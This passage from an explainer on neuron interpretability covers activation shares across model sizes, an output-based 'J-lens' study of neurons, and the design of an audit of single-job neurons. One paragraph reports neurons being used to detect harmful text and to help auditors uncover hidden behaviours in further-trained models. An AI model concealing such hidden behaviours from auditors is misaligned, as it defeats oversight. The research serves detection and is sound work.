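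In all four families of ordinary, dense models, the share fell as the models grew. In Google's Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. That is still nearly three times the 7.8% in Goodfire's model, so an audit of Gemma that examined only the strongest few percent of activations would miss many that the model needs. But the number of neurons needed rose, and the largest Gemma 3 needs about twenty times as many per token as the smallest.

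These figures make it risky to apply Goodfire's percentages to dense models, and they mean that more neurons have to be understood together to explain one prediction. They don't show that Gemma's neurons have several jobs each, because a network could use a fifth of its neurons on every token and still give each one a single job.

### Judging a neuron by what it contributes

Anthropic's November 2026 study, by Shone and Dunlap, counts something different. It addresses three reasons researchers gave up on neurons: a neuron fires on unrelated inputs, the representation of a concept can change from layer to layer, and facts seem to be spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap look at what each neuron contributes to the output, and test their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

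To read a contribution they use the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed to find the concepts a model is poised to put into words. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the calculation. Someone nudges the residual stream at one layer, records how the final layer moves in response, and averages this over many positions and prompts. The result is a matrix J for that layer, which describes its typical influence on the output. For a token with output vector u and a neuron with write direction w, the lens gives

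u · (J w)

The direct effect is u · w, without J. In a stream with two entries, suppose "Mary" has u = (1, 0), "John" has u = (0, 1), and the neuron writes w = (1, 0). Its direct effect is 1 for "Mary" and 0 for "John". If the later layers usually turn an increase in the first entry into an increase mostly in the second, so that J w = (0.2, 0.9), the lens gives 0.2 for "Mary" and 0.9 for "John". The neuron's main effect, on average, is to promote "John".

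Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually took changes to many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. The need to change so many helps explain why disabling a handful of "knowledge neurons" seldom changes an answer, though the many neurons involved can still be interpreted individually.

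The 1% is a share of cases, so it doesn't follow that 99% of neurons have a single job. If every neuron contributed two unrelated concepts in one case out of a hundred, the share would be 1%, yet no neuron would have a single job. The figure also counts only cases where a neuron contributes both concepts at once, so it would miss a neuron that mattered for one concept in one text and another concept elsewhere. A neuron's two poles may also promote different things.

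The lens can also miss an effect that depends on an unusual context, because it averages over many prompts. It expresses results as tokens, which suits a neuron that adds "John" better than one that sets the model's confidence.

Other Anthropic work has started from nearly the opposite premise. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* assumes that each neuron's activation contributes to several features, in ways that depend on context. Part of the disagreement is about how finely to divide features. A long list of features might have separate entries for the Gospel author and the password cracker, in which case the neuron that adds "John" would serve two features, even though it has one job when judged by its output.

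A more practical way to test whether neurons have usable meanings is to use them for a task. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their triggers and outputs and used them, without training, to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that had received further training. Because these neurons were picked for a purpose, the results show that useful neurons exist but provide little evidence about the typical neuron.

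### What to fix before counting

To settle the argument, auditors would need to choose their method before looking at any neurons. They would decide whether to count neurons or poles, set the activation threshold, and sample at random from every layer, because Cammarata finds that the share with a single job varies with depth. Preferably, they would report the share at several thresholds to show how quickly it falls as weaker activations are included.

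The choice of texts matters as much as the threshold. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability was originally meant to explain, and if possible predict, unexpected behaviour in new situations. Ordinary web pages are a poor sample of such situations. A pole that looks quiet or simple on them may have a second job on code, in a rare language or in a long conversation with a manipulative user. The audit should therefore choose several collections of text in advance and report the results for each separately.

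Deciding whether a neuron has a single job requires a test it can fail. One option is to write a description of the neuron from half the texts, then have a judge who hasn't seen the activations apply it to the other half, which includes deliberately chosen near misses. The description passes if its precision and recall both exceed a threshold set in advance. If a neuron has two descriptions, a second judge would decide whether they are related without knowing that they came from the same neuron. This judge would also see pairs of descriptions from different neurons. If the judge called those related nearly as often, the judgments of same-neuron pairs would be uninformative. Random directions in the same layer should go through the same procedure for comparison.

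The sample size needed depends on the question. A random sample of 500 neurons is enough to tell whether the share with one job is closer to 70% or 90%, but too small to rule out a rare and troublesome kind. If one neuron in a thousand were of that kind, the sample would miss all of them about 61% of the time, and reducing that chance to 5% would take about 3,000 neurons. In Qwen3-32B, one in a thousand is about 1,600 neurons.
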